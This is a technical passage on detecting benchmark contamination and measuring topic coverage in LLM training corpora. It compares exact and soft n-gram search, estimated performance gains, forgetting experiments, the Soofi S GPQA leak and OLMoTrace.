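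Exact matching flagged 338 questions, or 13.2%. The same mix of tests would contain about 329 dirty questions if each test had the dirty rate that infini-gram mini measured in DCLM-baseline, with MATH-500 standing in for MATH. The agreement may be partly luck, since the corpora and the matching units differ, but it suggests that the result isn't peculiar to FineWeb-Edu.

Soft search flagged 36 more questions, or 1.4%. The researchers read all 36 and labeled each one "semantic contamination" if the text had a similar meaning to the question, "template leakage" if the text differed in its numbers, and "false positive" otherwise.

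| Test | Semantic contamination | Template leakage | False positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| MATH | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| GSM8K | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| GPQA and HumanEval | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 11 | 7 |

The kind of match depends largely on the test's subject. Exam questions about facts reappear in training data with slightly different wording, while math problems reappear with different numbers.

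One MMLU question begins "The difference between dc and ac in electric circuits" and ends "in dc, charges flow", for the student to complete. A page in FineWeb-Edu has the same sentence without the first "in", and completes it with "in one direction". The question has 16 tokens, counting the comma, so it contains seven overlapping pieces of ten tokens. The missing word is the seventh token, which is in all seven pieces, so exact search finds none of them. Soft search finds them because dropping "in" lowers the score only slightly.

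An exact search can still find longer questions after such a change. A question of n tokens has n − 9 pieces, and changing one token breaks at most ten of them. A question of 59 tokens or more has at least 50 pieces, so at least 80% of them still match. This leaves fewer long questions for soft search to add.

In the MATH problem, two numbers have a sum of 25 and a difference of 11, and the answer is the larger number, 18. The version in the corpus has a sum of 139 and a difference of 19, so its answer is 79. A model that memorized this answer and repeated it would get the test question wrong. But the page also explains the method, and a model that learned it could solve the test question.

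In another MATH problem, a girl called Lara reads half as many pages each day as the day before and finishes a 248-page novel in five days. The corpus has the same problem with 310 pages, followed by a solution. Both versions use the name Lara, so they probably have a common origin, but two teachers could easily have written similar wording for the sum-and-difference problem independently.

In ten of the 11 cases, the new numbers change the answer. The exception is an MMLU question about two games with a fair coin. A player wins the first by throwing between 45% and 55% heads, and the second by throwing more than 80% heads. The student must choose either 30 or 300 flips for each game. The corpus version changes 80% to 60%, but 300 flips are still better for the first game and 30 for the second, so a model could repeat the memorized answer.

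Soft search accidentally matched an MMLU-Pro question, which asks for the eigenvalues of the matrix [[3, 1, 1], [2, 4, 2], [1, 1, 3]], with a programming lesson about sorting a list of lists. The lesson contains [[4, 0, 1], [2, 1, 3], [1, 2, 3]] followed by "what function". The matching text is mostly brackets, commas and digits. Different digits have similar word vectors, so long strings of numbers can match even when the text around them is unrelated.

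### Checking the labels

The researchers judged 29 of the 36 matches to be real contamination, a precision of 81%. Their list gives the corpus text for every match, so readers can check the labels. Some of the 18 cases labeled semantic contamination are doubtful.

Three of the matches are ordinary writing on the question's subject. An MMLU question about what factors increase the likelihood of burnout matched the heading of a health article about the risk of burnout. Another, about the two most common causes of foodborne illness in the United States and Europe, matched a sentence with a longer list of bacteria and viruses given as the most common causes. A third question, about the law on Native American graves, matched an article about the burial of Kennewick Man, an ancient skeleton. None of these pages contains the exam question, although the page on foodborne illness could help a student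 answer it.

The researchers classified such matches inconsistently. They counted a medical report on electrical brain stimulation for chronic pain as a false positive, although it repeats the MMLU item's wording at least as closely as the sentence on foodborne illness does.

The test also quotes an old account of telescope observations and a passage from the *Journals of the Continental Congress* of 1777. These two cases are also doubtful, because any large collection of historical writing may include the texts and, as with SQuAD, finding a quotation doesn't show that the question was there too. A third question quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor on the revolutions of 1848. The page with that quotation also has an exam question about it, so that label seems right.

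The last doubtful case is an ARC-Challenge question about which form of energy can travel through a vacuum, but the matching text is a question about which form cannot. The page has a question about what can travel through a vacuum just before the matching text, so a more lenient reader could count this case as a match.

Without these six, 12 cases of semantic contamination remain. A recount gives these results:

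| What counts as a correct match | Matches out of 36 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' labels | 29 | 81% |
| The same, without the six doubtful cases | 23 | 64% |
| Only the same question, without template leakage | 12 | 33% |
| The researchers' labels plus two more templates | 31 | 86% |

The two extra templates are the earlier problem about a greatest common divisor and a simple equation to solve for x. The researchers called both false positives, although they counted the division problem with new numbers as a leak.

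Someone removing leaked exam questions would want the third row, while someone checking whether a model has practiced a type of problem might prefer the last. At 33%, the matches are still quick to read because there are only 36.

About half of the 12 remaining questions differ from the corpus text only or almost only in punctuation. One, about optimistic households, lacks a comma after "the future". Exact search would probably have found these if it had removed punctuation first, as the rules for GPT-3 and PaLM do. Soft search was more useful for the math templates and the other near-copies, such as a bowling question that has "What do we call" instead of "What do you call".

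### The questions nobody checked

Both surveys measured precision much better than recall. Yoneda and colleagues read the 36 questions that soft search had added but not the 338 exact matches, most of which are probably real copies, given Liu's low false-alarm rate. They also did not check the 2,190 questions that neither search flagged, any of which might have a reworded copy in FineWeb-Edu.

If even 5% of the unflagged questions had an altered copy in the training data, soft search would have missed about 110 copies and found only 29 of 139. Its recall would then be 21%, though its precision would still be 81%.

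With these settings, the search is likely to miss some questions. At a threshold of 0.60, a ten-token piece can rarely differ by more than one short added or missing word, and 80% of the pieces have to match. The search would miss a question whose clauses appear in a different order, and most questions that had been reworded throughout.

Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) show how to test recall in *BenchMarker*. Their tool looks for multiple-choice questions online by sending each question and its answer to a search engine, then asking a language model whether the results contain the question. To check the tool, a researcher used four search engines to look up 229 questions by hand, including questions the tool had not flagged.

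The best version, which combined Google with OpenAI's GPT-5, had a precision of 86%. Its F1 score was 0.68, which implies a recall of only about 56%. The tool flagged about 70 of the roughly 124 questions that the researcher had found online. Balepur and colleagues explain that Google gives programs only some of the results it shows people. This recall figure doesn't apply to corpus searches, which have no such restriction, but it shows that a precise check can still miss nearly half of the questions it is meant to find.

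One could test soft search similarly by taking a random sample of unflagged questions and looking for copies with another method, such as comparing passage vectors and having a person read the results. If a sample of 300 turned up no copies, the share of unflagged questions with copies would probably be below 1%, or fewer than 22 of the 2,190. This estimate would still leave out copies that both methods missed.

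### Why other searches report very different rates

Spiesberger and colleagues found semantic duplicates of every MBPP problem and most of the CodeForces problems they checked. That finding and the extra yield of 1.4% can both be correct because the studies searched for different things in different text.

The number of test questions a search finds depends heavily on what counts as a match, even for a single test. Soft search requires most of a question's words to have close matches in the same order. Spiesberger and colleagues also accepted problems that are worded differently but solved by the same algorithm. On MBPP, infini-gram mini's exact search never marked more than 1.8% of the problems as dirty.

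Basic programming tasks appear very often in code, while a question about a particular economic model or court case may have few naturally occurring equivalents. HumanEval was the only programming test in the soft-search survey.

FineWeb-Edu consists of educational web pages. Olmo 3's training data also includes large amounts of code, as well as worked answers and practice problems from post-training. These are more likely than ordinary web pages to resemble test questions.

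Differences in method can also make a rate much lower. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) checked up to a million documents from each of four corpora, including DCLM. The DCLM check removed only 161 of 36,934 questions from seven tests, or 0.4%. Eight of the removed questions came from ARC-Easy and two from ARC-Challenge, although infini-gram mini marked about a third of its samples from both tests as dirty in DCLM-baseline.

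The small sample probably explains much of this gap. A question that appears on only a few pages of a very large corpus will usually be absent from a sample of a million pages. The check also compared the full text of each item, including all the answer options, so a page with only the question could match only part of it.

But the smaller check removed 80 questions from HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. In DCLM-baseline, infini-gram mini had classed none of the 1,000 HellaSwag questions it sampled as dirty and 341 as suspicious. The smaller check included the answer options and used a different matching rule, which may have revealed overlaps that the 80% rule excluded.

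Contamination rates look even smaller when they are measured as a share of training documents rather than of test questions, as Liu's are. In *K2-Horizon*, at most 0.01% of documents were contaminated in nearly all the datasets with any match. But even 0.001% of a billion-document corpus is 10,000 documents, which could contain most of a test if each had a different question. A developer can therefore accurately report that contamination is extremely rare in the training data even when the data contains a large part of a test.

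## When a match changes a test score

A match shows that the training text contained a test question, but not that this improved the model's answer. The model might have answered correctly without that text, or it might have learned nothing from one page among billions. To estimate the effect, researchers either compare a model's results on flagged and unflagged questions or train one model with the leaked text and another without it.

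### Estimated performance gain

Comparing a model's scores on flagged and unflagged questions requires no new training. The usual measure is the estimated performance gain, which is the model's score on the whole test minus its score on the unflagged questions.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and a search flags 200 of them. The model answers 150 of the flagged questions correctly (75%) and 400 of the other 800 (50%). Its score on the whole test is 55%, so the estimated gain is 5 points. The gain also depends on how many questions are flagged. If the search had flagged only two questions, and the model had answered both correctly while scoring 50% on the rest, the gain would be 0.1 points.

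The main weakness of this measure is that the flagged questions may be easier. Well-known facts appear on many web pages, so a search is more likely to flag questions about them, and a model is more likely to know the answers even if it was not trained on the questions. This could account for all 5 points in the example. One way to check is to give the same questions to a model trained without the matching text. If that model also does 25 points better on the flagged questions, they are probably easier.

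Comparing scores with and without the flagged questions can also understate how much matching training text helped the model. In the IronLLM report, Yang and colleagues removed the flagged questions from their tests. Most scores changed by less than 2.5 points, and some rose slightly. A rise means that the model did worse on the flagged questions than on the rest. If the flagged questions were harder than average, the matching text could have helped the model even where removing them barely changed its score or raised it.

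### Which matching rules predict a gain

Singh and colleagues compared matching rules by estimated performance gain, in a procedure they call ConTAM (Contamination Threshold Analysis Method). They reasoned that a good rule should flag the questions on which leaked text helped the model. They tested 13 benchmarks on seven models: four Llama 1 models from Meta, with 7 to 65 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), and three Pythia models, with 1.4 to 12 billion.

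Three of the four rules were versions of those used for GPT-3, PaLM and Llama 2. The fourth, longest match, counts only the longest stretch of a question that occurs in the corpus. Each rule gives every question a contamination score between 0 and 1, and a threshold separates contaminated questions from clean ones.

To choose the threshold, the researchers calculated

z = gain / (σ / √N)

where σ is the standard deviation of the model's results on the whole test and N is the number of clean questions. In the example above, σ is about 0.50 and N is 800, so the denominator is 1.8 points and z is 2.8. If a looser threshold flagged 500 questions and gave the same 5-point gain, z would be only 2.2. Choosing the highest z therefore favors the threshold that flags fewer questions.

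Ten of the 13 tests showed a significant gain under at least one rule. Across those ten tests and seven models, longest match revealed a gain in 54 of the 70 test-model pairs, compared with 33 to 37 for the other rules. It was the only rule that worked for GSM8K, MATH and MBPP. The other rules add up scattered matches, which can include the many stock phrases in math problems, such as "to make every square inch of the". Longest match did less well on HellaSwag, possibly because that test compares the probabilities of whole answers, which scattered fragments can affect.

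The researchers also varied the settings:

- **Length of the n-gram.** They tried 8, 10, 13 and 20 tokens, and values above 8 missed questions on which the models did better. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, 67.9% of questions had some match at 8 tokens but only 33.8% at 10. They didn't test values below 8, which might work better still.
- **Number of occurrences.** Ignoring n-grams that occurred only a few times in the corpus also missed such questions, so even one occurrence can matter. This doesn't prove that a model learned an answer from one page, because the corpus may also contain reworded copies.
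- **Skip budget.** Allowing up to five mismatched tokens hardly changed which questions ranked as most contaminated. Singh and colleagues suspect that this is because the budget covers only replaced tokens. They suggest a rule that also allows insertions and deletions, as soft search does, but they did not test one.

For the 65-billion-parameter Llama model, the estimated gains were about 25 points on Big Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, and 18 points on HumanEval. Meta, using longer matches, had reported no effect on either test for Llama 2. For the largest Pythia model, the gains were roughly 2 to 8 points.

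Larger models gained more in about half of the comparisons. On a few tests, including TriviaQA and HellaSwag, the smaller Llama models gained more, perhaps because the larger ones already scored too high to gain much.

Some of these gains probably reflect easier questions. The best threshold was only about 0.1 for several tests, so a single 8-token match could flag an 80-token question. In one GSM8K problem, Henry has to assemble 57 cars and 73 motorcycles, and the closest match in the training text was "cars and 73 motorcycles." The two larger Llama models solved it and the two smaller ones did not. Singh and colleagues think the match probably helped, but larger models are also better at arithmetic.

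Some developers still use longer n-grams. *HRM-Text* (2026), a report on two small models, describes a check with runs of 13 and 20 tokens. It reports no significant effect for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and a possible small benefit for the 1-billion-parameter model on DROP, a reading test. According to the ConTAM results, checks for runs that long would miss many relevant matches.

### Training with and without the leaked text

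Training one model with the leaked text and another without it avoids the problem of easier questions, because both models are scored on the same test. Ettinger and colleagues did this for a late stage of Olmo 3's training, using 100 billion tokens for each run. Removing the leaked text substantially lowered scores on DROP, SQuAD and a set of math problems called Minerva. The researchers also removed more than 60,000 DROP training questions, so part of the decline may come from less practice with such questions rather than from losing the test answers.

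The uncleaned data contained the complete GSM8K test, yet the model trained on the cleaned data scored higher on it. The developers of Marin, another open model, had seen the same effect and explained that the leaked copies had a different format from the one used in testing. A search can therefore find every question in a test even when the copies did not raise the score.

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, controlled how many times test questions appeared in the training text. They divided questions from seven tests into groups with the same mix of tests. They kept 10,000 questions out of the training text and inserted exact copies of the others between 4 and 144 times. They also removed near-duplicates so that a copy of one question would not give away the answer to another. The table shows the models' scores on each group.

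| Parameters | No copies | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

The researchers trained these models on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio recommended by an influential study of a model called Chinchilla. Developers now often use far more text. For example, Ai2 trained OLMo-7B on 17.5 times as many tokens per parameter as the Chinchilla study recommended.

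Training on more text weakens the effect. With 12 copies of each question in the training text, the smallest model gained 18 points when trained on twice the Chinchilla amount, but had no measurable advantage at 15 times the Chinchilla amount.

### How models forget test questions

To see how quickly the effect fades, Bordt and colleagues inserted all the copies during one early part of training. The model still did better on the copied questions after training on a Chinchilla-optimal amount of clean text. After five times that amount, the advantage had disappeared, even for questions copied 144 times. Some of the advantage remained when the researchers repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of using new text.

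They then added four copies of each question from four tests to OLMo-7B's training data. The model's scores rose by an average of 17 points, but it had lost 87% of that gain after 13% of the remaining training.

One cause of forgetting is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every training step. If the learning rate is γ and the decay setting is λ, each step multiplies the contribution of earlier updates by 1 − γλ. With γ at 0.0003 and λ at 0.1, this factor is 0.99997, so about 5% of an update's direct contribution remains after 100,000 steps.

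In the experiments, models forgot faster than this calculation predicts. The researchers therefore estimate that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data by the end of training, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. These estimates are less certain than the experimental results, because early text also influences what a model learns later.

These results may help explain why the largest Llama 1 model gained most on several tests in the ConTAM study. Meta trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 22 per parameter, but trained the smallest model on about 140 per parameter. The largest model therefore saw less new text, relative to its size, that could make it forget earlier text.

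Later experiments support the general pattern but show that forgetting is often incomplete. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) spread the copies throughout the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which used seven times the Chinchilla amount of data. Four copies raised scores by about 1 point, and 144 copies still raised them by 19. Copies of a popular test are probably spread through a real corpus in the same way.

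In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and randomly chose how often each test question appeared in the training data. With 100 billion training tokens, even one copy raised accuracy on some tests. The effects were weaker with 500 billion. When the researchers inserted the copies only in the first quarter of training, the final model had not memorized them. Copies inserted only in the last quarter had more effect than copies spread throughout training.

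Further training can also restore an advantage that seems to have disappeared. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, inserted five copies of GSM8K and MBPP near the start of a 25-billion-token training run. By the end, the contaminated models did little or no better than clean ones. The researchers then trained both on practice questions that were not from the tests, and the contaminated models scored more than 2 points higher in nearly every comparison.

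With ordinary fine-tuning, the contaminated models gained an advantage only on the leaked tests. With reinforcement learning, they also did better on related tests, so part of that gain reflects real improvement. The gaps are small, and the published error margins don't include variation between training runs. Still, an auditor should measure the gain on the finished model, since a check right after pretraining may miss it. Singh and colleagues tested only pretrained models.

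### Reworded questions and missing answers

The effect of inexact copies is less clear. In the *Hubble* experiments, models trained on reworded MMLU questions could not answer the originals, but in the fine-tuning experiments on Olmo 3, reworded questions raised scores.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test that requires written solutions. Up to 10 copies made little difference, but about 100 copies raised scores sharply. When the researchers reworded the questions or changed the numbers in them, the scores fell back to almost zero.

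Template leakage, which soft search often finds, may have done little to raise these models' scores, but a more capable model might learn the method from a problem with different numbers. The largest of these models had only 344 million parameters, and the clean models could solve almost none of the problems.

A matched question may also have little effect on the score if the training text doesn't include its answer. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports that leaked translation tests raised scores consistently only when the training text included both the original sentences and their translations. The gains were much larger for the bigger model.

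### The Soofi S incident

Developers often track test scores during training, but a leak may not be visible in them. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* describes such a case involving the model Soofi S. Its developers had built a dataset of reworded practice questions from 25 benchmarks, intending to use only the parts of each benchmark meant for training. GPQA has no training part, but its publishers had labeled the whole test "train", the default on the website that hosts it. The developers' software selected data by label, so the dataset included reworded GPQA questions in English and German.

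The model trained on this dataset during annealing, a late stage that used higher-quality data and made up about a quarter of the training. Its score on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%. The score did not jump when the leaked questions entered the data, and other scores also rose, including HumanEval by 18.3 points. Only a second training run without the leaked questions could show how much of the GPQA increase they caused.

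Outsiders discovered the leak by reading the published dataset. The developers then found that three other tests had entered the dataset in the same way. They removed GPQA from their results and recalculated the averages for every model they had compared.

They now check each dataset against a list of approved parts, which addresses the cause of the mistake. They also search the final training data for n-grams from their tests, but this search would probably miss reworded questions like these.

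### Choosing a threshold

The right threshold depends on its purpose. A developer cleaning data before training has no scores to consult and can afford a loose threshold, because deleting a few harmless pages from a huge corpus costs little. An auditor interpreting a finished model's score can choose the threshold by its effect:

1. Find the longest match for each question, starting from runs of 8 tokens, and record what share of the question it covers.
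2. Calculate the estimated performance gain and z at a range of thresholds.
3. Choose the threshold with the highest z, and read some of the questions just above and below it.
4. Report the threshold, the share of questions flagged and the estimated gain.

Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one will show a large gain by chance. To avoid this, the auditor can choose the threshold using half of the questions and measure the gain on the other half.

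Each test needs its own threshold. In the ConTAM study, the best thresholds were about 0.1 for MMLU but 0.35 to 0.40 for Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google. The best threshold varied much less between models on the same test. A single threshold of 80%, as in the two web-text surveys, helps find nearly complete copies but may miss partial matches that affect scores.

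This procedure fails when a search flags nearly all of the questions or very few. Soft search found additional matches for only 13 of the 400 MMLU questions that Yoneda and colleagues checked. A model's score on 13 questions has a standard error of about 14 points, so even a 20-point advantage could be due to chance. If the auditor searched for all 15,858 MMLU questions and soft search added the same share, it would match about 515 more questions, and the standard error would fall to about 2 points. The auditor could then test several similarity thresholds to find where the additional matches stop affecting the model's answers.

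## What a corpus covers, and what that says about a model

The same searches can measure coverage, meaning how much text about a subject a corpus contains. Someone might want to know whether a model had any chance to learn about a rare disease, or how much Latin it processed. A test question is a fixed text, but people can write about a subject in many ways, so an auditor has to choose which phrases to count.

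### Counting a phrase with its variants

An obvious way to measure coverage is to run a soft search and add up the counts of all the variants that concern the same subject. This works for the spellings of "olympic gold medalist", because no spelling contains another. It fails when one variant is part of another. Yoneda and colleagues searched 978 million tokens of French web text for "de la vérification formelle" ("of formal verification"), and the results included these four phrases:

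| Phrase | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| de la vérification formelle | 4 |
| la vérification formelle | 10 |
| sa vérification formelle | 1 |
| vérification formelle | 16 |

The counts add up to 31, but the term occurs only 16 times, because every occurrence of the first three phrases also contains the last one. This overlap occurs whenever a variant lacks a word at the beginning or end of the phrase. A variant that lacks a word in the middle, such as "importance of machine learning" for "importance of the machine learning", doesn't cause it. An auditor can avoid double counting by recording the position of each match and counting each passage once.

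Copied pages also raise the total. Since about half the documents in RedPajama are duplicates, a phrase that occurs 1,000 times there may come from far fewer original texts. The total shows how often a model could have processed the phrase, and the number of distinct documents shows how many sources used it.

To compare two corpora, the auditor needs to use the same similarity threshold for both. SoftMatcha 2 normally adjusts its threshold for each search, so the 20 phrases it returns from a small corpus may include looser matches than the 20 from a large one. The auditor should also divide each count by the size of its corpus.

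### What a zero means

When Yoneda and colleagues ran their 400 English queries on FineWeb-Edu, exact search found no match for 23 (5.8%), and soft search found none for 9 (2.3%). Soft search therefore found something for 14 queries that had no exact match.

These rates depend on the choice of queries. Gemini wrote the queries, of which 58% contained proper nouns and 20% were basic phrases. The researchers also adjusted the mix with follow-up requests, such as asking for more basic phrases. A list of surnames or local dishes would probably produce many more zeros.

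A match for a similar phrase doesn't show that the corpus covers the subject. Two searches in other languages found no exact match. The best match for a Chinese query meaning "travel from China to the United States" scored 78.3% and lacked only the particle 的, which didn't change the meaning, so the subject was present and the exact count of zero was misleading. For a German query about the bus from Graz to Vienna, the best matches were a bus from Vienna to Munich (54.5%) and a taxi from Graz to Vienna (52.4%), so neither was about that bus.

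At the usual 45% cutoff, both queries count as found. The same may be true of some of the 14 English queries, so the drop from 5.8% to 2.3% doesn't show how many subjects exact search had missed.

A loose threshold makes this problem worse, and SoftMatcha 2 loosens its threshold most when the corpus has little or nothing on the subject. The demo's extended search mode returned 40 phrases for "ai may replace fifty percent of jobs" by accepting scores as low as 27%, far below the usual cutoff.

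Even a strict threshold can let through matches about a different subject. When Yoneda and colleagues searched about a billion tokens of Russian for "I really love coffee", they found three exact matches, followed by "I really love tea" at 77.8% and "I really love cocoa" at 74.2%. Without the three exact matches, the search would still have returned the tea sentence with a high score, and someone who looked only at the scores would conclude that the corpus covered coffee.

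The auditor therefore has to read the matches before treating a subject as present. Before treating it as absent, the auditor can search for something that ought to be in the corpus, written in the same language and script. For example, if a search for a subject in romanized Hindi finds nothing, the auditor can search for common romanized Hindi greetings. If those are missing too, the corpus probably lacks romanized Hindi altogether, and the auditor can conclude little about the subject from the first search.

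Finding no matches in a sample is even weaker evidence of a phrase's absence than finding none in the full corpus. The 8.6-billion-token sample that Yoneda and colleagues used for many tests is about 1/160 of FineWeb-Edu. A phrase that occurs 160 times in the full corpus would occur once in such a sample on average. If its occurrences are spread independently, the probability that the sample contains none is (1 − 1/160)^160, or about 37%. That probability falls to 5% only if the phrase occurs about 480 times.

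### Harmful passages

Developers who want to remove dangerous text need to find it in all its wordings. Deguchi and colleagues searched for "homemade bombs" in Japanese as well as English, using the Wikipedia articles in a corpus built to train Japanese language models.

| | English Wikipedia | Japanese Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 3.4 billion words | 1.1 billion words |
| Exact matches | 107 | 27 |
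| Exact matches per billion words | 31 | 25 |
| Soft matches | 1,473 | 42 |
| Soft matches per billion words | 433 | 38 |

Exact search finds the subject about equally often in the two encyclopedias, but soft search finds it 11 times as often in the English one as in the other. The soft-search comparison is unreliable because the researchers used different word vectors and thresholds for the two languages, and a similarity of 0.5 in one set of vectors doesn't correspond to the same closeness of meaning in another. An auditor comparing languages would have to read a sample of matches in each and estimate how many are relevant.

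Vector search was less helpful in the examples the researchers picked from its top ten results. It returned articles about fireworks for the Japanese query, and articles on a nuclear bomb and on common misconceptions for the English one. It also doesn't show where in an article the relevant words are, and it can miss an article that contains the exact phrase.

These counts don't measure harm directly, because they don't separate instructions for making a bomb from reports of an attack. An encyclopedia probably has far more reports than instructions, so a developer who deleted all 1,473 passages would remove a lot of historical material. Soft search is more useful here for collecting candidate passages, which a person or a second program can then sort.

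### Latin and other languages with less text

Deguchi and colleagues intended their Latin searches for readers who study how the language was used. The query *factus est* ("he was made" or "it was done") matched its plural, *facta sunt*, as well as *creatus erat* ("he had been created") and *mortuus esset*, a form of "he was dead".

As with *post* and *ante*, no threshold separates these words properly, because *creatus* had a similarity of 0.65 to *factus*, while *facta*, another form of *factus*, had only 0.56. The search suits a scholar who is looking for examples and can judge each one. For measuring how often Latin authors used a particular verb, an exact search for all its forms would be more accurate, even if there are many.

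The choice of vocabulary can make a search miss text in languages other than English. For each of these languages, Yoneda and colleagues started with vectors for 2 million words but kept only the top 524,288 to make searches faster. This probably matters most for languages with many inflected forms, because each form is rarer than the word as a whole. A common Russian noun, for example, might lose its vector only in a rarely used case.

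For a language without good vectors, infini-gram mini's byte index may be a better starting point, because it can count any string in any script. But the searcher has to supply the variants, and no index can find text that is missing from the corpus. mC4, for example, leaves out most romanized South Asian text.

### How word frequency relates to test scores

Measuring coverage is useful partly because it may predict what a model can do. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* tests whether models score higher on a benchmark when its words appear more often in their training text. The researchers used the same method to train models from scratch on four corpora (C4, DCLM, FineWeb-Edu and OpenWebText), so differences in training method could not explain the results. The models came in three sizes, from 400 million to 3.36 billion parameters.

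They measured the match between a test and a corpus with unigram cross-entropy:

UCE = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)

Here Q(w) is the word w's share of the test, P(w) is its share of the corpus, and Σ sums over every word in the test. The result is in bits, and it is lower when the test's words are more common in the corpus.

Suppose half the words in a test are "the" and half are "enzyme". In one corpus, "the" is one word in 16 and "enzyme" is one in 1,024. The base-2 logarithms of 16 and 1,024 are 4 and 10, so the cross-entropy is (4 + 10)/2, or 7 bits. In another corpus, "the" is equally common but "enzyme" is only one word in 4,096. The logarithm for "enzyme" is then 12, and the cross-entropy rises to 8 bits.

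Both corpora in this example contain both words, so checking for their presence would show no difference. Likewise, each of the real corpora contained nearly all the words in the tests, but the frequencies of those words differed between corpora.

The researchers reported that lower cross-entropy went with higher scores on all ten tests they used. The educational pages in FineWeb-Edu matched the science tests best and produced the highest scores on them. DCLM did best on tests about social situations and everyday events. C4, an older corpus that people generally consider lower in quality, matched HellaSwag and PIQA best and produced the highest scores on them.

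These corpora also differ in subject, style and quality, any of which could explain the scores. To reduce this problem, the researchers selected documents from within a single corpus. For each document, they calculated how removing it would change the cross-entropy with seven tests, then discarded those that worsened the match most. They kept 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the corpus and trained a 1.34-billion-parameter model on 70 billion tokens from each selection, repeating each run three times.

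On DCLM, the average score on the seven tests rose at every step toward a smaller, better-matched selection. Each bit of cross-entropy corresponded to a difference of about 14 percentage points in that average. The average on four other tests showed no such trend, although those tests shared about 60% of their word use with the first seven.

Selecting text with the right words raised scores on the tests the researchers had selected for, but did not make the model better in general. The measure also ignores word order and meaning, so it cannot show whether a corpus states a particular fact. A corpus in which "enzyme" appears often might contain good explanations of enzymes or only detergent advertisements. The tests scored models by which answer they assigned the highest probability, so familiar words could raise a score even if the model had learned no new facts.

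### Tracing an answer back to the training text

An auditor can also start with something a model wrote and look for its wording in the training data. OLMoTrace does this for Ai2's OLMo models, whose full training data is available to search. Liu, who led the tool's development, describes in his dissertation how it highlights parts of an answer that occur word for word in the training text. A reader can click on a highlighted part to see the documents that contain it. Liu suggests using the tool to check facts, trace expressions that seem creative, and investigate how a model learned to do a calculation.

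The tool uses the suffix array's ability to find the longest beginning of a phrase that occurs in a corpus. Take the earlier nine-word corpus, "the cat saw the dog and the cat ran", and suppose a model writes "the cat saw a dog and the cat ran". The search works as follows:

1. Start at each word of the answer and find the longest run from there that occurs in the corpus. From the first word, the run is "the cat saw". From the second, it is "cat saw".
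2. From "a", there is no match, because the corpus doesn't contain that word. From "dog", the run is "dog and the cat ran".
3. Discard every run that lies inside a longer one. This leaves "the cat saw" and "dog and the cat ran".

Each starting word needs only one lookup, and the program processes all of them in parallel. It then ranks the documents with BM25, using the whole answer as the query. Brighter highlights mark the parts whose documents are most relevant. In Liu's measurements, the highlighted parts averaged 10.4 tokens.

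In the example, changing one word broke a nine-word match into pieces of three and five words. Researchers found the same weakness when they tested the tool on code with renamed identifiers. If the model had rephrased the whole sentence, the tool would have highlighted nothing useful, even if the fact came from a single page. An answer without highlights may therefore still depend closely on particular training documents.

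Soft search could find some of these altered passages but would take longer. A 500-token answer contains 491 overlapping ten-token runs. Yoneda and colleagues measured a median search time of about 90 ms on FineWeb-Edu, so at that speed, searching for the runs one after another would take about 44 seconds. The real time would probably be longer, since most of their queries had five tokens or fewer. A practical compromise would be to run soft search only on sentences the reader wants to investigate.

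### Models whose training data is unpublished

For a closed model, an auditor can search the live web instead of an index of public text. Balepur and colleagues compared the two approaches on the 229 multiple-choice questions that a researcher had looked up by hand. A little over half of the questions were online.

The first approach was their tool's web search, with Google as the search engine and GPT-5 as the judge. The second searched an infini-gram index for the question's exact text and flagged the question if that text occurred at least once. The third column below is calculated from the published accuracy and F1 scores.

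| Method | Agreement with the labels | Questions flagged, out of 229 |
|---|---|---|
| Google with GPT-5 as judge | 71% | 81 |
| Google, flagging any question with a search result | 73% | 95 |
| infini-gram, OLMo 2 training data | 56% | 172 |
| infini-gram, C4 | 56% | 217 |
| infini-gram, Dolma | 53% | 135 |
| infini-gram, DCLM-baseline | 52% | 206 |
| Flagging every question | 54% | 229 |

Balepur and colleagues' comparison is weak evidence for their conclusion that web search with a judge detects online questions better than an exact index does. The agreement figures support the conclusion, but the number of flagged questions suggests that something went wrong with the infini-gram check. It found 90% of the questions word for word in DCLM-baseline. The earlier survey with infini-gram mini never flagged more than about 40% of any test in the same corpus, even though it required only 80%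 of a question's text to match. Balepur and colleagues used different questions, taken from the training portions of 12 tests, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Flagging every question for which Google returned a result was slightly more accurate than having GPT-5 judge the results, but Balepur and colleagues kept GPT-5 because it also explains its decisions. A perfect judge could have reached only 80%, because Google gives programs incomplete results. The choice of search engine mattered more than the judge. With GPT-5 as judge, agreement was 54% using Brave's results and 64% using Perplexity's.

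The labels also record only whether a question was online when the researcher looked. A page may have appeared after a model finished training, or the developer may have excluded it from the training data. Balepur and colleagues assume that a question on the web is probably in the training data of at least one language model. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that any particular model was trained on the question. Searching a crawl dated before the model's release at least rules out pages that appeared later.

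### Testing the model instead of the corpus

Some methods look for signs of memorization in the model without using the training data. The most common kind, membership inference, checks whether a model assigns a text unusually high probability. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) reviews these methods and cites a study in which membership inference performed barely better than chance on Pythia models. That study compared text from the Pile's training portion with similar text that the developers had held back.

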